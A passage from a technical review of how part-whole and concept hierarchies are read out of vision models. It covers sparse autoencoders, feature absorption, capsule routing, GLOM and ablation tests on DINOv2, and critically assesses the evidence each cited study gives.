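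To link an earlier concept to a later one, the method first finds a direction in the earlier layer that separates examples of the earlier concept from random images. It then takes examples of the later concept and asks whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's features closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is the share of examples for which it would. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that this interpretation needs.)

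These links measure influence inside the network, which co-occurrence can't measure. Suppressing a discovered concept also reduced classification accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction. But many kinds of evidence can influence a concept. In a network that recognises jays, bird parts, tree branches and background all contributed to later "bird" concepts. In another that recognises tow trucks, "wheel" and "asphalt" contributed to "wheel on the road". An ear and a lead could similarly both be linked to "dog" because each is evidence for a dog. The final layer of the jay network also separated blue jays from other jays, so one graph can contain parts, surroundings and subtypes.

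### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring features without class labels. It rewrites an embedding $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_k$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction in the embedding space. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate copy $\hat x$. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

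Each feature defines a group made up of all the images or patches on which it is active. If the "terrier" group lies inside the "dog" group, the features appear to form a category hierarchy. An ordinary sparse autoencoder does nothing to arrange its features in levels, so researchers have built versions that do. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the embedding on its own, and each larger one adds features to those before it. This encourages broad features in the smallest dictionary and more detailed ones in the additions.

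*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) runs a child dictionary only when its parent feature is active. The read-out itself therefore guarantees the nesting, since "corgi" can never be active without "dog".

### DINOv2 and the ImageNet hierarchy

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the class token at each of 40 layers of DINOv2. Each had 12,288 features. For a feature $k$, let $C_k$ be the set of ImageNet classes that activate it, $h_k$ the smallest WordNet group that contains them all, and $L(h_k)$ the set of all ImageNet classes in that group. The study measured

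$$\text{height}=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{c\in C_k}\mathrm{dist}(c,h_k),\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}.$$

Height is the average number of steps from the classes up to the group, and coverage is the share of the group that activates the feature. Suppose "dog" contained only two terriers and two hounds, with "terrier" and "hound" as intermediate groups. A feature active on both terriers would have height 1 and coverage 1. A feature active on one terrier and one hound would have height 2 and coverage 0.5. Both numbers are needed because a feature that responds to a single class automatically has full coverage.

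The results changed with depth:

- In the early layers, the class token carried almost no usable information about the image. The autoencoders could copy it with very few active features, and linear classifiers could not recognise classes from it.
- At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven kinds of bird, about 12% of the bird classes.
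- By layer 36, 90 features responded to several classes and covered their WordNet group completely. The groups included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

The paper states in its discussion that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but its results show the reverse. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches, so its lack of information in early layers is weak evidence about the patch embeddings there, which might already separate broad categories.

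Complete coverage of recognisable groups is good evidence that the late class token reflects some of WordNet's categories, but the evidence is limited. The 90 features are under 1% of the dictionary, and small groups are easy to cover. For example, covering "whales" takes little more than one feature that responds to both orcas and grey whales. The study also lacks a comparison with features from an untrained network or with a scrambled WordNet tree, which would show how many complete groups arise by chance.

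The measure can also confuse a part of an object with the object's category. The class token summarises the whole image, so a feature that detects dogs' ears could be active for every breed. Its classes would then be exactly the dogs, with complete coverage, and the measure would record it as a feature for "dog". The study's maps of the image areas behind a feature could reveal this mistake, but its scores use only the classes.

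### Insight's families of concepts

*INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to patches, so each feature has a location. The system starts with CLIP's patch embeddings and averages each one with those of similar patches in the same image. A small added network, trained to imitate DINO's affinity matrix, determines which patches count as similar. The averaging reduces noise in the embeddings, but a patch showing a dog's ear may then carry information from the rest of the dog.

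The autoencoder has 8,192 features, which Wittenmayer and colleagues call concepts, and on average 12 are active on each patch. It uses the Matryoshka design with six nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has about 66 concepts. With $\hat x^{(j)}$ for the reconstruction from the $j$th dictionary, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rec}}=\sum_{j=1}^{6}\lVert x-\hat x^{(j)}\rVert_2^2$$

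together with a small term that revives unused features. The training data consisted of roughly two billion patches from captioned web images. The final reconstruction accounted for about 73% of the variation in the embeddings, so the concepts omit some of what the patches contain.

The six dictionaries do not themselves say which concept belongs under which. For that, Insight calculates how reliably one concept accompanies another. If $A_{ji}$ is the strength of concept $j$ on patch $i$, and $\mathbb 1_{j'i}$ is 1 when concept $j'$ is active there and 0 otherwise, the confidence is

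$$D_{j,j'}=\frac{\sum_i A_{ji}\,\mathbb 1_{j'i}}{\sum_i A_{ji}} .$$

The sum runs over all patches in all training images. When $D_{j,j'}$ is at least 0.75, Insight makes $j'$ a parent of $j$. A concept can have several parents, so the resulting graph is not always a tree. For example, "military vehicle" has both "motor car" and "military service" as parents.

The method then names each concept by comparing it with words encoded by CLIP's text encoder. Later dictionaries hold only what the earlier ones missed, so the method adds the parents' directions to a concept's own before looking for a name. A wrong parent can therefore also distort the child's name.

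Wittenmayer and colleagues compared the concepts with human outlines on PartImageNet. For each annotated region in each image, they took the concept with the highest IoU, which could differ between images even for the same part. Insight averaged 44.3%, compared with 32.2% for PatchSAE, an earlier patch-level method. When one concept had to match a part across images, Insight's average fell to 15.3% and PatchSAE's to 13.1%. Insight often has a concept that fits the ear in a given image, but much less often has a single concept that reliably marks ears across images. Neither score measures the links between concepts.

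In a user study of the links, people saw images of two linked concepts and rated how related they were from 1 to 5. More than 80% of the ratings were 3 or higher. The study included random pairs as a check, but the researchers excluded anyone who rated one of these above 3, which guaranteed low scores for random pairs. More importantly, high ratings show that Insight finds sensible associations, but they don't show what kind of association each link represents. "Dog", for example, is closely related to "terrier", "ear" and "lead".

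### Subtypes, parts and companions

The links in Insight are deliberately broad. Wittenmayer and colleagues describe both a leatherback turtle and a turtle's shell as children of "turtle". Other families link a material to things made of it, or place "solar panel" and "charging" under "electricity", although the pictures share no visual pattern. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, similarly count both "tennis is a sport" and "a racket is an aspect of tennis" as links from general to specific. One of their requirements is that an active child should imply an active parent, and both "terrier" and "dog's ear" meet it as children of "dog".

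An invented example shows how little co-occurrence can distinguish. In each of 100 photographs, one dog covers 40 patches. Ten of the dogs are terriers. Each dog's ears cover four patches, and its collar covers another four. All concepts have the same strength wherever they are active, and "dog" is active on all 40 patches, including those with the collar.

| Concept | Active patches | Confidence from concept to "dog" | Confidence from "dog" to concept | Share of the dog covered when present |
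|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 10 × 40 = 400 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Ear | 100 × 4 = 400 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Collar | 100 × 4 = 400 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% |

Insight would make all three concepts children of "dog". Their confidences are identical because the formula adds up patches without recording which image they came from. Adding them up separately for each image would distinguish "terrier", which covers the whole dog in a few photographs, from "ear", which covers a small piece of the dog in all of them. This test could still fail if "terrier" responded only to a terrier's face, because the subtype would then look like a part.

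The last column doesn't separate the ear from the collar. The links depend on which photographs people took. If photographs of collars on a shop shelf supplied more than a quarter of the collar concept's total activity, its confidence towards "dog" would fall below 0.75 and the link would disappear, which would separate the two. But enough photographs of loose wheels in a garage would also break the link between "wheel" and "car", even though a wheel is part of a car.

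Wittenmayer and colleagues point out that counting by patch prevents links between things that merely appear in the same scene, such as a cow and a field. This is an advantage over counting by image, but it helps less with a collar, whose patches also contain fur. Averaging similar patches may further blur the distinction between collar and fur.

The formula also doesn't account for how common the parent is. If a concept is active on 80% of all patches, the confidence from any unrelated concept to it would be about 0.8, so it would become that concept's parent. Few concepts can be that common when only 12 are active at a time, but the most general ones are the most likely to be wrongly assigned as parents. Two concepts that nearly always occur together can also exceed the threshold in both directions, which would make each the parent of the other.

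Insight's graph has one node for "ear" no matter how many dogs are in the picture. Even if the part were identified correctly, the graph would show only that ears of this kind occur on dogs, and couldn't show which ear belongs to which dog.

### How dictionary size changes the apparent levels

The features also depend on the autoencoder. A larger dictionary may split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so that "dog" is replaced by features such as "terrier" and "poodle". *Tree SAE* (2026) describes dictionaries that learn the narrow features without learning the broad one. A reader who finds only breeds might conclude that the model has no "dog" level, even though a smaller dictionary would have included a "dog" feature.

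In *absorption*, the dictionary keeps a general feature, but that feature fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traces this to the sparsity penalty. Let $d$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length one for "dog" and "terrier", and suppose a terrier's embedding is $d+t$. A dictionary with $d$ and $t$ needs two features of strength 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary that replaces $t$ with $(d+t)/\sqrt2$ needs only this one feature, with strength $\sqrt2$, which gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the embedding perfectly, so training favours the second, in which the "dog" feature does not activate on terriers.

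Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the more general one stopped responding whenever both were present. They found the same pattern in every language-model autoencoder they tested. For example, a feature for words that start with S did not respond to the word "short". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general feature comes to mean "none of the listed subtypes".

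Each outcome gives a different hierarchy for the same embeddings:

| Dictionary | Active on a terrier | Active on a poodle | Apparent hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and specific features | dog, terrier | dog, poodle | both breeds under "dog" |
| "Dog" absorbed into "terrier" | terrier | dog, poodle | only "poodle" under "dog" |
| "Dog" split into breeds | terrier | poodle | two unrelated kinds |

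Even partial absorption can remove a link from Insight's graph. If "dog" is inactive for 30% of the terrier concept's activity, the confidence drops to 0.70 and the graph loses the link. The Matryoshka design should reduce the problem, because a small dictionary with no "terrier" feature still needs "dog" to reconstruct terriers. It helps less when both features first appear in the same dictionary. Grandien and colleagues tested current methods on visual data and found that absorption still damaged the hierarchies. They also describe a milder form in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger.

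Making the dictionary smaller doesn't solve this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and sparsity. It also describes the opposite fault, in which a dictionary with too few features may merge things that tend to occur together, such as dogs and leads. Repeating the analysis with several dictionary sizes and training runs would show which links persist. Olson and colleagues used a single dictionary size and penalty, so their count of 90 complete groups might change with either. A Matryoshka design still needs repeat runs because, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, it doesn't guarantee the same features in each run.

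Absorption could affect parts in the same way. If an "ear" feature absorbed "dog", the "dog" feature would not activate on the ears, and a map of its activity would show a dog with its ears missing. The ears would then look like separate objects, even if the model's embeddings on them still encoded "dog".

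## Models designed to expose a part-whole hierarchy

All the read-outs described so far work on models that nobody designed to contain a hierarchy. The alternative is to build a network whose internal state is the hierarchy, with one component for a mug's handle, another for the whole mug, and a visible link between them. Reading the groups would then take very little extra machinery, with less risk of mistaking the read-out's structure for the model's.

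Part-whole hierarchies are hard for a neural network to represent because every image needs a different tree, while a trained network's wiring stays the same. An ordinary program can set aside memory for each new part and store a pointer to the object it belongs to. Hinton explains in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) that a neural network can't assign neurons to new nodes as they are needed. Hinton and his collaborators have tried two solutions. Capsule networks reserve a group of neurons in advance for each kind of part. GLOM, a later proposal, gives every location in the image its own vector at every level of the hierarchy.

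### Capsules and routing by agreement

A capsule is a small group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, should give the probability that a particular part or object is in the image. The vector's direction should encode the *pose* (position, size and orientation) and other properties of that part or object. Tilting a mug should therefore change the direction of the mug capsule's vector but not its length.

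The best-known capsule network is CapsNet, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. The formulas here follow the version that Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, put to the test. For each capsule $i$ in one layer and each capsule $j$ in the next, a learned matrix turns the part's vector $u_i$ into a prediction of the whole's vector:

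$$\hat u_{ij}=W_{ij}\,u_i .$$

Capsule researchers call a part's prediction of the whole's pose a *vote*. For example, an upright handle at the right of the picture implies an upright mug just to its left. The mug's body gives a second prediction of the mug's pose. If the two predictions match, the handle and body probably belong to one mug, because unrelated parts would rarely agree by chance.

Routing by agreement turns these matches into links. It repeats three steps:

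$$c_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}},\qquad v_j=g\Bigl(\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{ij}\Bigr),\qquad b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+\hat u_{ij}^{\top}v_j .$$

The weight $c_{ij}$ is the share of part $i$ that goes to whole $j$. The function $g$ shortens a vector from length $s$ to $1-e^{-s}$ without changing its direction. The last step raises the weight of any vote that points the same way as the combined result.

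Suppose the next layer has one capsule for mugs and one for kettles. The handle and the body both vote $(1,0)$ for the mug, but the handle votes $(0,1)$ for the kettle and the body votes $(0,-1)$. With every weight at 0.5, the mug votes add up to $(1,0)$, which $g$ shortens to length 0.63, while the kettle votes cancel. The weights towards the mug then rise to about 0.65 in the second round and 0.80 in the third.

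The final weights serve as the tree, known as a *parse tree* by analogy with the diagram of a sentence's grammar. Active capsules are its nodes, and $c_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from a part to a whole. Because the weights from each part add up to 1, routing, like a clustering algorithm, returns a complete set of links even in an untrained network or for an image of pure noise.

### Testing the parse trees

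Mitterreiter and colleagues tested whether these links behave as a parse tree should. They trained 121 architectures on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They trained the digit networks on ordinary examples and tested them on AffNIST, in which the digits are rotated, sheared, rescaled and shifted. Their main experiment used ten networks, each with four layers of 16 capsules and a fifth layer of ten capsules, one per digit.

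If the links describe individual images, they have to change from image to image. For each capsule, the researchers measured how much its weight towards each of the $n$ working capsules in the next layer varied across images. They compared this with an ideal capsule that always picks exactly one target and picks all $n$ equally often:

$$\text{routing score}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{std}(c_{j})}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)}} .$$

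The ideal capsule scores $n$, and a capsule with the same weights for every image scores 0. Mitterreiter and colleagues call the score the expected number of targets, but this description is loose, because a capsule that switched evenly between two of seven targets would score about 2.9 rather than 2.

| Capsule layer | Working capsules | Active on an average image | Routing score to next layer |
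|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 of 16 | 16.0 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 11.2 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 5.6 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 3.5 | 3.78 |
| 5 (digits) | 10.0 of 10 | 3.1 | none |

The researchers conclude that routing in the middle layers is almost static, and they attribute the fourth layer's higher score to the class labels, which act directly on the next layer. The scores are low partly because few capsules in the later layers still work. When divided by the number of available targets, the scores for the four layers are 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38, so routing in the middle layers is not much more static than in the first, and it falls well short of the ideal in every layer.

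Static routing can be correct. If handles occurred only on mugs, the handle capsule should always send its whole output to the mug capsule. A network with fixed links could also produce a different tree for each image by switching capsules on and off, but the table is evidence against that here. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active on every image, so none of them marked a part that only some digits have. The fourth layer had about six working capsules, too few to give each of the ten digits its own node, although their directions or combinations could still distinguish the digits.

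The capsules' lengths also changed with pose, when they should have stayed the same. Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated, sheared, rescaled and shifted the images and compared each capsule's length before and after. In every layer they checked, the correlation between the two lengths fell as the changes to the images grew stronger. The first capsule layer already had this problem, so better routing alone wouldn't solve it.

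Capsules go missing because, during training, the correction to a capsule's outgoing matrices is proportional to the capsule's own vector, and the correction to the vector is proportional to those matrices. Once both are close to zero, neither can recover. In one network with 32 capsules per layer, 29 in the fourth layer had died. The last layer avoids this problem because training raises or lowers its capsules directly according to the labels.

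The researchers also trained networks with every routing weight fixed at the same value, which gives all images identical links. On AffNIST, all 21 of the best architectures were more accurate with fixed weights, and the top one rose from 88% to 92%. The paper treats this as a general result, but its CIFAR-10 figures contradict it. On CIFAR-10, routing by agreement did at least as well in all 21 architectures listed, and three of the deeper networks barely learned with fixed weights, scoring between 13% and 21%. So routing can help a network learn, but this doesn't show that the links describe parts, and in a five-layer CIFAR-10 network the middle layers had routing scores of only 1.37 and 1.61.

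These experiments cover the original routing method but not its many variants. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect variants that use the same softmax weights to have similar trouble. A more direct test would use objects whose parts are known in advance, and SynDaCaTE, a synthetic dataset for capsule models, is designed for this. Modi and Rawat (2026) raise similar doubts about stacking capsule layers in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*. They argue that routing information gets noisier from one layer to the next and that adding layers appears to make this worse.

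### GLOM's columns and islands

Hinton had already attributed the weakness to a different design choice, reserving each capsule for a fixed type of part. A headlight sits in a car much as an eye sits in a face. If one capsule represents both, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if each has its own capsule, the network can't apply what it has learned about one to the other. Votes are also a problem when a part is ambiguous. A circle that might be an eye has no orientation, and its place in the face depends on whether it is the left or right eye, yet in one later capsule model its vote stays fixed during routing.

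GLOM avoids both problems in principle, but Hinton warns at the start of his article that it doesn't describe a working system. In the proposal, each image patch has a *column* with one embedding for each level of the hierarchy, perhaps five levels. A column on a nostril might hold vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All columns share the same learned networks.

The embeddings start out vague and settle over repeated updates. With $e_{\ell,x}$ for the embedding at level $\ell$ and location $x$, each update takes a weighted average of four terms:

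$$e_{\ell,x}\leftarrow \alpha_1\,U(e_{\ell-1,x})+\alpha_2\,D(e_{\ell+1,x},x)+\alpha_3\,e_{\ell,x}+\alpha_4\sum_y w_{xy}\,e_{\ell,y},\qquad w_{xy}=\frac{e^{\beta\,e_{\ell,x}\cdot e_{\ell,y}}}{\sum_z e^{\beta\,e_{\ell,x}\cdot e_{\ell,z}}} .$$

The network $U$ predicts the whole from the part below it, and $D$ predicts the part from the whole above it. $D$ also needs the location, because the same mug vector must produce "handle" in one place and "body" in another. The third term is the previous value. The last term is an average over nearby columns that gives more weight to similar vectors, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight depends on similarity. This makes similar neighbours more alike until whole regions share nearly the same vector. Hinton calls such a region an *island*, and islands should be larger at higher levels.

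For the mug on the table, four columns might settle like this, with equal letters for matching vectors:

| Level | Handle patch | Upper body patch | Lower body patch | Table patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | S | S | S | S |
| Object | M | M | M | T |
| Part | h | b | b | t |

Each island is a node of the tree, and the columns link the nodes. The handle's column contains h, M and S, so the handle is part of the mug and the mug is part of the scene. No clustering algorithm is needed to determine the order of merging. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (Culp, Sabour and Hinton, 2022) describes the islands as a parse tree that forms anew for each image while the network's connections stay the same.

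The scheme handles occlusion and repeated objects, which are difficult for other read-outs. If a spoon hides the middle of the mug, the pieces on either side can still share the vector M, because an island needn't be connected. A second, identical mug should get a different vector, since an object's embedding includes its pose relative to the camera. The two mugs would then stay separate instead of being grouped by kind, as seems to happen in the last layers of DINOv2.

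But the islands don't have to form a tree. They nest only if any two columns that match at the part level also match at the object level. In the simplest version of GLOM, two columns with the same part vector produce the same prediction from $U$, which favours nesting, but the other three terms may differ and could give the columns different object vectors. Islands are also only *nearly* uniform, so someone still has to choose how similar two vectors must be to count as equal. This choice creates the same conflicts as a threshold on an affinity matrix.

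The designer also chooses the number of levels in advance. In the mug picture the table has no parts, so its column repeats the same region at two levels. If a scene had more levels than the columns can hold, some would have to be left out. Hinton suggests that people deal with this by shifting attention, so that a face, for example, replaces the whole scene and leaves room for the details of an eye.

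### GLOM in practice

Three attempts to build a model that exposes a part-whole hierarchy differ mostly in how much the labels specify. Garau, Bisagno and colleagues introduced Agglomerator in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (2022). *Agreement aware and dissimilarity oriented GLOM* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a modified version. The third model is by Modi and Rawat.

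| Model | Training images | Labels used in training | How the researchers scored the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerator | Toys, digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Class of the whole image | Pictures of the islands |
| Agreement-aware GLOM | The same five sets | Class of the whole image | Similarity of embeddings at each level, pictures |
| Modern GLOM | Faces from CelebA-HQ | Regions at all five levels | Accuracy of region labels on one face |

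Agglomerator was an early full implementation. Its training first brings together the top-level embeddings of images from the same class, then freezes the network and adds a classifier. Neither step specifies what the lower levels should contain, so any parts found there would have emerged from training.

Garau and colleagues trained a five-level model based on GLOM, and their evidence that it learned a part-whole hierarchy consists of pictures. They reduced each embedding to two numbers and drew it as an arrow. In a photograph of an aeroplane, neighbouring arrows mostly point in different directions at the first level. At the next three levels, the arrows form patches on different parts of the plane, and at the fifth they form two islands, one for the plane and one for the background. GLOM predicts this pattern, but reducing the vectors to two numbers can hide large differences between them,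 and the researchers picked the examples. None of the five datasets has outlines of parts to check the patches against.

Classification accuracy doesn't show whether Agglomerator has formed islands. Its error on CIFAR-100 was 41%, half the 82% reported for CapsNet, so the design copes better with more varied images. But after 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, its error was 12.8% with attention between columns and 12.7% without it. Garau and colleagues say this attention is key to forming the islands. If so, the error rate is about the same whether or not the islands form.

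Zeng and colleagues later found direct evidence of trouble. They measured how much the embeddings at one level vary across the image, after scaling each to length one. Up to a constant factor, their measure is

$$V=\frac1N\sum_{x=1}^{N}\lVert f_x-\mu\rVert^2=1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2,$$

where $f_x$ is the scaled embedding at location $x$ and $\mu$ is the mean of all $N$. Larger islands should make $V$ smaller at the top. In Agglomerator it was larger at the top than at the bottom, the reverse of what GLOM requires.

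Their remedy adds a fifth term to the update. It pulls two embeddings from the same image together if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and pushes them apart otherwise. The threshold is 0 at the bottom level and −0.2 at the top, so more pairs count as alike at the top. With this change, $V$ was lower at the top than at the bottom on all five datasets. The researchers set the thresholds to get this result, so the greater agreement at the top is mostly a product of the design. Which patches are grouped together might still depend on what the network learned.

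$V$ is also a poor measure of islands. The earlier mug picture has 6 handle patches, 34 body patches and 156 table patches. If different islands have vectors at right angles, a perfect part level gives $V\approx0.335$ and a perfect object level gives $V\approx0.325$, only 3% less. Making all the vectors more alike could lower $V$ far more without forming any clear groups, and $V$ reaches its minimum, 0, when every patch has the same vector.

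The pictures are similarly hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues report that the added term gives the top level finer detail and a clearer division between object and background. A top level for objects should have that clear division, but finer detail is less obviously a good sign, since detail within the object belongs to the levels below.

### Five levels of a face

Modern GLOM has the most detailed output of the three and the least evidence that its levels emerged. Modi and Rawat defined the hierarchy themselves and trained five classifiers, one per level, on its labels. The finest level has 11 classes, including left eye, right eye, upper lip and background. The second merges the two eyes into one class, the two eyebrows into another and the parts of the mouth into a third, leaving seven classes. The third combines eyes and eyebrows into "upper face" and nose and mouth into "mid face".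 The fourth has face, hair and background, and the fifth merges face and hair. The tree is the same for every face.

Much like GLOM, the network has a vector for each location and level, with one network passing information up and another passing it down. Modi and Rawat want the vector for each part to settle at a fixed angle to the vector for its whole, which they call a *canonical lock*. In small demonstrations, part vectors ended up at right angles to the whole. The researchers acknowledge that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles anyway, but reply that the network could be trained to produce other angles. Such training wouldn't show that the network had discovered how parts relate to wholes. They also found that their settling procedure converges even when the starting vectors are random, so convergence doesn't show that the islands are meaningful.

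The reported tree is the list of the five classifiers' outputs at each pixel, and it doesn't use the islands. An ordinary segmentation network trained on the 11 finest classes could produce the same five levels with a lookup table that maps "left eye" to "eyes", "upper face" and "face". The table would always give nested groups, even if the network represented no level above the finest.

Modi and Rawat leave their main measurements to a later paper, but they give the accuracies for one face:

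| Level | Number of classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 11 | 91.9% |
| 2 | 7 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 96.9% |
| 5 (coarsest) | 2 | 98.2% |

Accuracy dips at the second level, which couldn't happen if the model applied the merging rule, because every pixel labelled correctly at the first level would also be correct at the second. If the figures are shares of pixels, at least 1.9% of the pixels were right at the first level and wrong at the second. For example, a pixel might be labelled "left eye" at one level and "skin" at the next. The five outputs for this face therefore don't form a consistent tree, even though the labels did.

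This is still a reasonable way to build a face parser, and tests on more images might show that it is a good one. But high accuracy at the "mid face" level would mean that the network had learned the researchers' definition of a mid face. The network may not have grouped the nose and mouth together before it was trained on those labels.

### What a named level represents

Training determines whether the rows of vectors marked "part" and "object" in a diagram of one of these networks represent parts and objects. In CapsNet, the training labels give a meaning only to the last layer's capsules, so capsules in earlier layers can go inactive or respond to every image. In Agglomerator, the labels act only on the top level. A row called "part" could therefore hold colours, textures, a blurred copy of the object or very little. Modi and Rawat similarly report that an earlier version of their model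 relied on the assumption that a transformer's successive layers encode successive levels of parts and wholes, which they now consider wrong.

GLOM predicts that the columns for a mug's handle and body, which look different, will contain nearly the same vector at the object level and clearly different vectors at the part level. It also predicts that the columns of two identical mugs will differ at the object level. Running the part, object and class probes separately on each level of a trained GLOM would test this. If the part probe worked equally well on every level, or worked best on the one called "object", the level names would be wrong whatever the islands looked like.

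For a model with labelled levels, such as Modern GLOM, the useful control is to train the same network on a false hierarchy. This would keep the 11 finest classes but merge them arbitrarily, for example the left eye with the lower lip and the nose with an eyebrow. If the network learned the false hierarchy as quickly and accurately as the real one, its success with the real hierarchy would be evidence only that it can learn the labels it is given. If the real hierarchy were much easier to learn, one would still need to control for nearness, as with the part probe, for instance by merging half the nose with one cheek.

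## Tests of where groups come from and whether the model uses them

A model may not use the information that a probe detects. In the earlier example of embeddings with an object code $o$ and a part code $p$, suppose that every later computation multiplies $p$ by zero. A part probe would still score perfectly on these embeddings, but erasing $p$ would not change the model's output.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and measure the effect on the output. They can change the image, for example by moving one distant piece of a shape, or they can change the network's internal state. The bluntest way to change the internal state is ablation, which removes or scrambles a component or signal inside the network. A related experiment disables a component and then runs a probe on a later layer, which tests where the decoded signal comes from but not whether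 the model uses it. Both kinds of result are easy to overinterpret, because damaging a network nearly always makes it worse at something.

### Scrambling the same-object signal in DINOv2

Li and colleagues intervened at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where their same-object probe was most accurate. They assumed that each patch embedding $h_i$ is the sum of ordinary features $f_i$ and a *binding vector* $b_i$ that marks the object the patch lies on. They calculated the binding vector from the probe's weight matrix $W$ and randomly exchanged these vectors among the patches of an image, which amounts to

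$$b_i=Wh_i,\qquad \tilde h_i=h_i-b_i+b_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the patches. A patch on the mug might then carry a binding vector from the table.

They also tried the opposite, which they call injection. They used the annotators' outlines to move each binding vector towards the average for its object. Full injection gives every patch of an object the same binding vector.

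| Change at layer 18 | Semantic segmentation, mean IoU | Instance segmentation, mean IoU | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Half injected | 44.91% | 36.37% | not measured |
| Fully injected | 43.59% | 37.02% | not measured |

Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with a class, while instance segmentation also has to separate objects of the same class. Shuffling removed about 11% of the semantic score and 20% of the instance score. This difference supports the researchers' interpretation that the signal distinguishes individual objects, because such a signal should matter more for instance segmentation.

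For each condition, however, Li and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the network's final layer to do the segmentation, so the scores measure how much useful information remains in that layer. The DINO loss, which measures how badly the student's output matches the teacher's, rose by about 9%. This is better evidence about whether the model uses this information, because the loss is part of the model's own training task. To calculate it, the researchers used the same pretrained network as student and teacher, and left out two of DINOv2's training terms, including the one for the patch-level task.

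The main weakness is that neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control that shuffles an equally large but randomly chosen component of the embeddings. Segmentation depends on each embedding describing its own place in the image, so moving almost any information to the wrong patches should reduce the score. The vector $Wh_i$ also contains more than a code for the object. Multiplying by $W$ strengthens or weakens the embedding along each of the probe's directions, and those directions may also carry location, colour or class. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split into features and binding is an assumption, and that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on downstream tasks.

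One suitable control would replace $W$ with $QWQ^{\top}$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. This changes the probe's directions but keeps their strengths. The control would also have to match the overall size of the disturbance, because embeddings vary much more along some directions than others.

Another control would exchange binding vectors only among patches of the same object. This would scramble anything the vectors encode about a patch's own place or appearance but leave the object code in the right region. If the scores fell much less than under a full shuffle, the full shuffle's damage would come mainly from mixing objects. The same design could test for a part level with binding vectors from a part probe. One would shuffle the vectors separately within the mug's handle and within its body, then across the whole mug. If only the wider shuffle raised the loss, the later layers would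 be using a distinction between handle and body.

Injection improved instance segmentation by less than two points, even though the researchers had supplied the correct outlines. This shows that the later layers can pass on the injected signal, but not that they normally rely on it. Semantic segmentation fell slightly below its original score under full injection, perhaps because averaging erased useful differences between patches of the same object.

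Li and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with the attention weights in the next layer. For an image of two identical cars and a boat, they found correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers, which they take as evidence that the model uses the signal to direct attention. But the probe's scores account for only 3% to 4% of the variation in attention, and nearness could explain a correlation this small, since neighbouring patches often lie on the same object and may attend to each other for other reasons.

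### Attention heads that follow an outline

Tartaglini and Lepori investigated which components produce the same-object signal. They focused on continuity, the *Gestalt principle* that pieces forming a smooth line tend to look like one thing. Psychologists proposed the Gestalt principles in the early twentieth century to describe how people group what they see. Breaking up the outlines of their identical blobs had lowered the accuracy of same-object probes in all seven models they tested. The loss was 6 to 12 percentage points for blobs and 9 to 17 for open curves.

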